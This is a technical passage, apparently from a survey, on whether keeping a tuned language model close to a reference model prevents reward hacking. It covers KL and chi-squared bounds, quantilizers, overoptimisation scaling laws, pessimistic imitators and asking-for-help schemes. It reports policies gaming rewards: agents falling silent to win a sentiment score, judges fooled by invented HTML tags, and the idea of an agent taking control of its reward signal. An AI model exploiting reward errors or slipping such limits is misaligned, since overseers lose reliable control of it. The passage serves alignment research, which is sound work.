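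where the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of the probability ratio $D_\pi / D_{\text{train}}$ over the policy's own answers, minus 1. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error on the training data is 0.1. At a divergence of 3, the average error can reach 0.2. At 99 it can reach 1, which is the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing. The reference model enters only because Tang and colleagues assume that it wrote the compared answers. New prompts add to the divergence as well, and a penalty on the policy's answers does nothing about that.

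In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues measured how much less accurate a reward model is on answers unlike its training data. They trained another model to predict the text in that data, and used it to check whether each token of a new answer could plausibly have occurred there. The reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when every token passed and 58.1% when some failed, where guessing would give 50%. Answers that failed became more common as training went on, so part of the drop may be because training selected answers that the reward model overrates.

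Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that fail the check and leaves the rest unchanged. With this method, the gold score kept rising at KL distances from the initial model where runs with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse. Distance from the initial model is evidently a poor guide to where the reward model is accurate. The method doesn't require the trained model to stay close to the initial one, but it does assume that the reward model is accurate on answers that resemble its data.

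### How common a rare behaviour can become

Suppose the reference does something bad with probability $p$, and the policy does it with probability $p'$. Sorting all answers into just two groups, bad and not bad, can't increase the KL divergence. So if the divergence is at most $K$ nats,

$$p' \log \frac{p'}{p} + (1-p') \log \frac{1-p'}{1-p} \le K$$

The terms $p' \log p' + (1-p')\log(1-p')$ add up to no less than $-\log 2$, and $-(1-p')\log(1-p)$ is never negative. This leaves $p' \log(1/p) - \log 2 \le K$, or

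$$p' \le \frac{K + \log 2}{\log (1/p)}$$

For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million under the reference and a limit of 10 nats, the bound is 10.69/13.82, or about 0.77. Solving the original inequality gives 0.76, so the simplification hardly matters here. Ziegler and colleagues held their cheerful policy at 10 nats. At that distance, a policy could do something about three quarters of the time that the reference does once in a million answers. From 13.8 nats upward, the policy could do it every time.

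Even a small limit on the KL divergence can let a rare behaviour become much more common. A limit of 1 nat allows the same behaviour to reach 9.5%, and a limit of 0.1 nats allows 1.2%, a 12,000-fold increase. Raising a behaviour from a tiny probability $p$ to a much larger but still small probability $\alpha$ requires a KL divergence of roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/p)$ nats, which depends mainly on how often the new policy does it and only weakly on how rare it was before. A KL limit is therefore a weak safeguard against a behaviour that is disastrous even at 1%. Developers also average the divergence over prompts, so a policy can average 0.1 nats while diverging by 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

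These are worst cases, and training would approach them only if the bad behaviour earned a higher reward. The standard objective can also be stricter than its KL divergence suggests. If rewards span a range $R$, the ideal policy can't multiply any answer's probability by more than $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can reach at most about 2.2%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about $10^{43}$, so the bound offers no protection.

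### Quantilizers

A limit on the probability of every action is much stronger than a limit on an average. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by measured reward and then samples from the reference, restricted to the top fraction $q$. Those actions had a total probability of $q$ under the reference, so restricting to them divides each one's probability by $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, and if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference's.

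The table compares three kinds of limit. Each is just loose enough to let the policy sample from the reference's top 1%.

| What is limited | Limit | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| Largest probability ratio for any answer | 100 | 0.01% |

Best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference has a similar guarantee. If the reference produces a bad answer with probability $p$, best-of-$n$ returns a bad answer with probability at most $np$, because it can return only an answer that appeared among the $n$ draws.

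The guarantee applies to each decision separately. If an agent makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A quantilizer also can't prevent harm that the reference often causes, and at $q$ = 1% it does no better than the reference's best 1% of actions. A smaller $q$ would allow better actions but weaken the guarantee proportionally.

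### What happens as the policy moves away

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, although the score used in training kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

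$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was gentler. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results at up to 60,000.

For the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did, partly because a policy can change in many ways that are unrelated to reward. A safe KL distance found with one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

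They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, but a newer experiment had a similar result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8B Llama model against a judge built on Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward to a similar degree. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs with a language model as judge, by contrast, a penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing. These findings are compatible if the penalty works by limiting how far the policy moves, which helps a run that would otherwise go too far, provided the penalty is strong enough.

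To use closeness to the reference model well, a developer has to know where to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality may start to fall before the measured reward levels off, so the developer needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from the reward. DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and related methods.

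More preference data allows a policy to move further, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove that with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2sM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and $s$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful limit on KL therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify about 6 extra nats.

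Their experiments covered that range, with a 70B gold model and reward models of 0.6B to 4B. For the smallest reward model, with noiseless labels, the best gold score fitted the square root of $\log M$ very well ($R^2$ = 0.992), but it fitted $\log M$ almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted sampled answers and didn't train policies. The theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise between answers, so the formula probably understates how much the data helps.

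Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the reward model on new comparisons as the policy moves. If $k$ equal rounds cover the total distance $d$, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. This fits the safety argument, since each new set of comparisons makes the reward model reliable near the current policy. It also means that the right anchor changes as new comparisons are collected, however good the original reference was.

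### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso ask what a KL penalty can guarantee if the reward is the true value of an answer plus an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error $X$ has a heavy tail if $P(X > t)$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$.

If the reward's error has a heavy tail, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. It gives the reference's usual answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, an answer with an enormous error. Suppose the error $X$ satisfies $P(X > t) = t^{-3}$ under the reference. If the policy raises the share of answers with errors above 1,000 to 1%, its average reward rises by more than 10, and its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives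 answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the reward also rises by more than 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes in either case. With a tail that isn't heavy, such as $P(X > t) = e^{-t}$, both strategies would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

In the heavy-tailed case, the normalising factor $Z(x)$ in the exact solution is infinite at every β, so the standard objective has no best policy. The theorem proves only that these bad policies exist, and training might never find one. Capping the reward rules them out, but a capped reward can misrepresent the goal when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with financial returns.

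Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the ideal policy's true value without limit if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. To check whether tails are light in practice, they looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would move the policy 13.35 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

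Light tails aren't enough, because the error must also be independent of true value. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for high scores gains nothing in the limit. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is the likely reason. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

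### Rewards that correlate with the true goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. In RLHF, this is the SFT model. A measured reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, average traffic speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it block motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic speeds up while the cars stuck behind them wait indefinitely.

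They prove a guarantee for this setting. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and let $G$ and $\tilde{G}$ be the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\;\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of the remainder's standard deviations, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward rises by at least 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 16 for the same proxy gain, the true reward could fall by up to 0.5 standard deviations.

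Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a chi-squared penalty. As an answer's log-ratio grows, the KL penalty on it grows linearly, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially and so discourages answers that the base policy would almost never give. In their RLHF experiment, the true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best-tuned penalties, it was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the drop, but the difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27).

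In tasks with many steps, it mattered more whether policies were compared by their actions alone or also by the states patients reached. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, yet patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The base policy scored −72.6. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on states and actions together gave −47.6. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single chatbot answer, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds long conversations.

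Using the base policy as the standard also has a drawback, because a tuned model that does harm exactly as often as the SFT model did isn't reward hacking under this definition. *Wrong the Same Way*, a paper from November 2026, shows how closeness can preserve such a fault. Suppose a faulty checker accepts both real solutions and cheats. Both earn the same reward, so the ideal policy keeps them in the reference's proportions. In one of the paper's settings, training with a very weak penalty or none would have made cheats rarer among the accepted answers. A penalty of β = 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

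### Pessimistic reward models

If the trouble is that a reward model overrates unfamiliar answers, a developer can try to correct those scores directly. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), Xu, Kang and colleagues do this with a method called PET. They start from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 answers from the SFT model. They then adjust the reward model $r$ to minimise

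$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{picked answer})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{reference answer})\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss on the human comparisons and λ is its weight. The first two terms push down the scores of the answers that the reward model itself favours. The last term resists that wherever the comparisons show that such answers really are better.

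This was tested on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. The measure was how often a 32B Qwen model preferred the policy's summary to the human one.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

The penalty was essential with the ordinary reward model but made results worse with the pessimistic one. However, the best result in each row is nearly the same, so on this task correcting the reward made the penalty unnecessary but did not clearly improve the best result. On film reviews, where the true reward was known, PET without a penalty scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a penalty and 95.0% for DPO.

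PET still depends on the reference in several ways. The SFT model generates the 64 candidates, and its answers are the baseline against which the reward model becomes pessimistic. The theoretical guarantee compares PET only with policies that the preference data covers. A distance of 114 nats from the reference puts no meaningful limit on a policy's rare behaviours, and summary win rates can't show whether the policy kept the SFT model's behaviour elsewhere.

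### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues, whose work on resets came up earlier, leave the reward model alone and change the optimiser. They maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, as resets seem to do. To apply it, they compute the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. In one set of runs this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor next to the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

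The reasoning is that two nearly identical answers should have nearly the same true quality, so if the reward model scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. Narrow peaks in the reward tend to contain such pairs. The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't do. But the training runs fit the idea. When a policy trained without a penalty began to get undeserved high scores from its judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, the size of the gradient also rose.

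| Task, Qwen 2.5 model | Fixed KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions, 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Everyday instructions, 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Everyday instructions, 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language model judges, 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model judges, 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, program checks the answer, 0.5B | 44.2% | 56.2% |
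| Mathematics, program checks the answer, 1.5B | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The first three rows give win rates, and the others give accuracy. Gradient regularization did best in every row, with the largest margin where a small model was the judge. When a program checked the answers, it also beat training without any penalty by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Resets did slightly better with the most accurate of three reward models for everyday instructions, so the advantage of gradient regularization over resets seems to come mainly from better results with weak rewards.

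The objective contains no reference model, but the policy still starts from an instruction-tuned or SFT model, and the reward model is trained on samples from that starting policy. For everyday instructions, the researchers also stopped training early based on win rate, which limits how far a policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization does not address a reward model that is wrong in the same way over a wide range of answers. In that case there is no narrow peak to avoid, and the method could even steer training toward the error. A general preference for longer answers may be an error of this kind.

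## References that only imitate trusted people

A KL penalty protects best against behaviour to which the reference gives zero probability, because a policy that showed it even occasionally would incur an infinite penalty. Developers may know people they trust never to do certain things, but nobody can write down the exact probabilities of a person's actions. The reference is therefore at best a model that predicts what such people do, and a good predictor leaves some probability on actions they would never take.

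A reference model trained to imitate trusted people still gives some probability to actions they would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable optimiser can exploit this probability, and that training the reference model on more data barely helps.

### Close to the model, far from the people

Training a predictor makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})$ small, and the penalty in preference tuning keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{model})$ small. A developer who trusts the people wants $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{people})$ to be small, but the first two don't guarantee this, as an example with just two possible actions can prove. They would if KL divergence satisfied the triangle inequality, which ensures for ordinary distances that two points near a third are near each other.

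Suppose the trusted people always choose A, while the model gives A 99% and B 1%. The people's divergence from the model is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the model predicts them very well. If the policy is an exact copy of the model, its divergence from the model is zero. But the policy sometimes chooses B, which the people never do, so its divergence from the people is infinite. Making B rarer brings the people's divergence from the model as close to zero as we like, but the policy's divergence from the people stays infinite as long as B has any probability.

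The example also shows why predictors give unlikely options some probability. Assigning 1% to something that never happens adds 0.01 nats to a predictor's loss each time, whereas assigning zero to something that does happen makes the loss infinite. If B has a 1% probability under the reference and earns a high reward, a policy can choose B every time with a KL divergence of only log 100, or 4.6 nats.

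### Why a careful predictor leaves room for simple behaviour

The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that could generate the data and gives a program of $n$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Suppose this predictor is given a long record of trusted people's actions, and an agent then acts under a limit on its total KL divergence from the predictor. The proof has five steps.

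1. Choose an event that has never occurred and that a short program can recognise. It could be the first time that the next action would probably send an email to the White House.
2. Take any program that predicts the people, and add an instruction: after this event, predict that they will do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. The addition must specify the event, the reward, how near to the maximum to go, and a search for suitable actions. Call its length $\Delta$ bits.
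3. The longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Because the event has never occurred, the two programs have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can separate them.
4. The same is true of every program. When the event occurs, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's total weight is therefore on programs that expect the people to start maximising reward.
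5. The predictor thus gives every sequence of reward-maximising actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that a reward maximiser would give it. An agent that switches to maximising reward has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta \log 2$, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats.

(The published formula divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That gives a looser bound, which is also true.)

If the addition takes 100 bits, switching uses at most 69 nats of the agent's limit once, whether the agent then takes ten actions or a million. Over a million actions, that averages at most about 0.00007 nats per action. Before the event, the agent can copy the predictor, which uses none of its limit.

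The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so an event that is still unprecedented tends to need a longer description. But the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a trillion steps, the next power of two is step $2^{40}$, about 10% further on. Reaching that step is an unprecedented event, and a program can identify it using little more than the number 40. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

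The researchers take the claim that maximising reward is harmful from earlier work, not from the theorem. That work argues that nearly perfect scores on an imperfect reward often require something bad, such as an agent taking control of its own reward signal. The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. A tight enough limit over the agent's whole lifetime could still exclude that policy, but nobody knows how to calculate the right limit, because there is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program for a task.

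The argument depends on optimisation, because if we only sample from the predictor, the unwanted behaviour appears only with the small probability the predictor assigns it. Cohen and Hutter therefore argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring actions, even if the reference never takes them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that only optimal actions gain probability under such a limit, so it would fail even if the reference imitated the trusted people perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the policy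 from taking actions that the reference would never take.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real predictor has this weakness, the researchers set up conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained with PPO wrote the teacher's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

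Mixtral was also the reference. The usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence had worked badly. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation and let it decide where to use it. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

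The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and since every reply was rewarded separately, many empty exchanges probably gave more total reward than a few cheerful ones. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent used little more of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agents used almost their whole budget switching to silence and only partly succeeded.

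GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the teacher named first.

| Teachers compared | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the KL budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. This fits the idea that switching to empty replies uses up KL divergence only once, and it is a good reason to track the total for a conversation as well as the average per token.

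These results support part of the theory. Mixtral gave enough probability to a simple, unhelpful behaviour for an optimiser to make it dominant while moving only modestly away from Mixtral. They don't support the claim that policies close to the maximum reward are simple because they are close to the maximum. Silence is simple whatever its reward, and it scored well because of a quirk in this reward, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment also used an ordinary conversation and a single base model, so it didn't test the role of unprecedented events or the effect of more training data.

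Evidence for the gap between model and people is indirect too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the source of the training data, although it is within 10 nats of the model. The inference would hold if the agent were almost always silent. But if only half of an agent's conversations went this way, a human frequency of one in 22,000 would guarantee only that the distance is at least 4.3 nats. Mixtral's training text may also include scripts, templates and badly formatted transcripts in which a speaker's name often has nothing after it. Mixtral could then be an accurate model of its data, and the mistake would be to treat that data as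 a record of good teachers.

### Whether the result applies to real training

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may not spread its probability the same way. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem there should worry anyone whose predictors are becoming more careful. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't tell us how large the problem would be in a real model. A network could give a strange behaviour much less probability than the ideal predictor would, or much more.

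The agent was also weak, with a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations and another small network to estimate future rewards. A stronger agent would probably find strategies that get more reward within the same budget. The reward was crude too, and almost any developer would have noticed that it favored silence. The theory is about rewards whose faults are harder to see, and the experiment provides little evidence about how often those occur.

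Real preference tuning rarely sets a hard limit on KL divergence, but 10 or 20 nats would not be a large one. Averaged over the whole transcript, it is less than 0.1 nats per token, compared with about 0.4 for Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful policy. With a fixed penalty weight, the outcome depends on how much reward the switch can gain. At DeepSeek-R1's weight of 0.001, 20 nats reduce the reward by only 0.02.

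At β = 0.1, a switch that adds 69 nats of KL divergence reduces the reward by 6.9. A chatbot that receives a single reward between 0 and 1 for each answer could never offset that. An agent that gains an extra 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps would gain 10 in total, which is more than enough to offset it. The theorem therefore seems most relevant to agents that collect rewards over long periods, and to training with a very weak penalty.

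Some developers now drop the penalty or reset the reference, so the paper's description of all leading language models as tuned toward a purely predictive model no longer holds. An SFT model still predicts its example answers, so the argument applies to it. Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to predict anyone, and the resulting checkpoint's probabilities may be further from those of any trusted person.

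### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like the ideal predictor, it keeps a weight for every model of the people it imitates. It ranks the models from highest to lowest weight and considers a model only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

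Suppose three models remain plausible, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second model | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Third model | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Weighted average | 69% | 27% | 4% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 15% | 0% | 25% |

With the weighted average as the reference, a policy that always chooses C incurs a penalty of log 25, or 3.2 nats. The penalty is infinite with the pessimistic imitator, even if the policy chooses C only occasionally, because one plausible model of the people assigns C zero probability.

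The guarantee follows almost at once. If the true description of the people is among the plausible models, the lowest probability for any action can't be higher than the people's own. Lower reference probabilities only increase the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{people})$$

and any policy within a given limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people. If the true description had an initial weight of $w$, it stays among the plausible models forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Setting α to a hundredth of $w$ makes that 99%.

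This solves only the problem of the missing triangle inequality. It protects completely against things the trusted people never do, but the usual weakness of a KL limit remains for things they do rarely. It also requires the true description of these people to be among the models from the start, which is unrealistic for any computer model of a human being.

The main cost is the requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over an infinite future, the expected total is at most

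$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The requests must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound is enormous. With two actions, $w$ = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it is about $5 \times 10^{19}$.

Their toy example went much better than that. The imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent who normally did it. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help 487 times on average, though on most steps there was nothing to recommend. No client quit, which they would have done if the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes.

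An optimiser tied to this imitator must also be able to decline to act, because the imitator may allow no action in an unfamiliar situation. Somebody has to be available when that happens. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues concede that avoiding everything radically unlike human behaviour could limit a very capable system. They also could not test the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute the imitator, even approximately, for a model the size of Mixtral.

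### Later work on asking for help

More recent proposals also defer to someone in unfamiliar situations, and some don't need a model of the trusted people. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which considers a large loss, $-L$, possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If $L$ is 1,000, a plan that would raise the reward from 0.9 to 1 isn't worth a 0.02% chance of the loss. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

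The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. The second result directly addresses the simple, unprecedented events in the 2024 theorem. But the agent is a version of AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner built on Solomonoff induction, so no computer can run it either.

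Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) avoid the Bayesian calculation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent asks the mentor for help when its situation is too far from those it has already seen, assuming that what it has learned carries over to similar situations. Its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, but the shortfall can shrink very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall falls in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps, and describing a conversation would take far more than ten numbers.

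Consensus sampling, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), is the closest thing to a practical version for language models. It uses several existing models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, although nobody needs to know which ones. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average across all the models. For example, if $s$ = 2 and one model assigns an answer a probability of 0.3 while two others assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts that answer about once in every 100,000 times it is drawn. If the algorithm has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it returns no answer. The chance that it gives an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest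 models.

In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources produced pictures with a hidden credit card number. Consensus sampling never returned any of those pictures, and the share of prompts for which it returned no picture fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Kalai and colleagues present this as a check that the method works as predicted, since the source with the hidden number was unusually easy to detect.

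Text is harder, because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer. The overlap between them can shrink exponentially with length, and the algorithm would then nearly always decline. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for declining too often and proposes a variant that always answers, if necessary by choosing a candidate it had rejected. Its safety guarantee holds only if it very rarely has to do this. If the chance of accepting an answer were one in 10,000 per round, the variant would have to use a rejected candidate after 20 rounds 99.8% of the time. It also gives up the option to decline, which makes pessimism safe when the models disagree.

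A developer could apply the same idea in preference tuning by using the lowest of several models' probabilities in the ordinary KL penalty. In the earlier example of combining two references, answer B would start from 2.0% after rescaling, lower than under any of the three rules compared there, so this would discourage harmless but rare answers even more. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Models trained on much the same web text could all give too much probability to the same odd behaviour, and taking the lowest estimate wouldn't correct that.

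## Whether closeness to a reference is a sound alignment principle

So far, closeness to a reference has mostly been a technique for keeping text coherent, limiting some reward hacking and preserving behaviour that the feedback does not determine. A stronger view, conservatism toward a reference, treats closeness as a principle that a model should keep the reference's behaviour unless there is sufficient reason to change it. This differs from a KL penalty because the principle allows exceptions for good reasons, while the penalty for a nat of divergence is the same whether training is removing a fault or adding one.

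### Arguments for staying close

The most familiar argument for staying close to the reference is that developers have tested it and haven't tested the new policy. This argument assumes that the tests covered the relevant behaviour, that people will use the new policy much as they used the reference, and that the test results still apply to a policy close to the reference.

Closeness to a well-tested model can give a weaker guarantee about rare behaviours than a small direct test. Suppose reviewers have checked a million of a released model's answers and found no case of some dangerous behaviour. With 95% confidence, the rate is then below about 3 in a million. If a new policy has an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats from that model, its rate could still be as high as 1.3% under the inequality used earlier for rare behaviours. Checking just 1,000 of the new policy's own answers and finding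 no case would lower the limit to 0.3%. If the developer instead capped each answer's probability under the new policy at twice its probability under the released model, the limit would be 6 in a million.

A long record of use is more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, because users may come across them. But only a released model has such a record, and an unreleased SFT model may have had less testing than the policy that replaces it.

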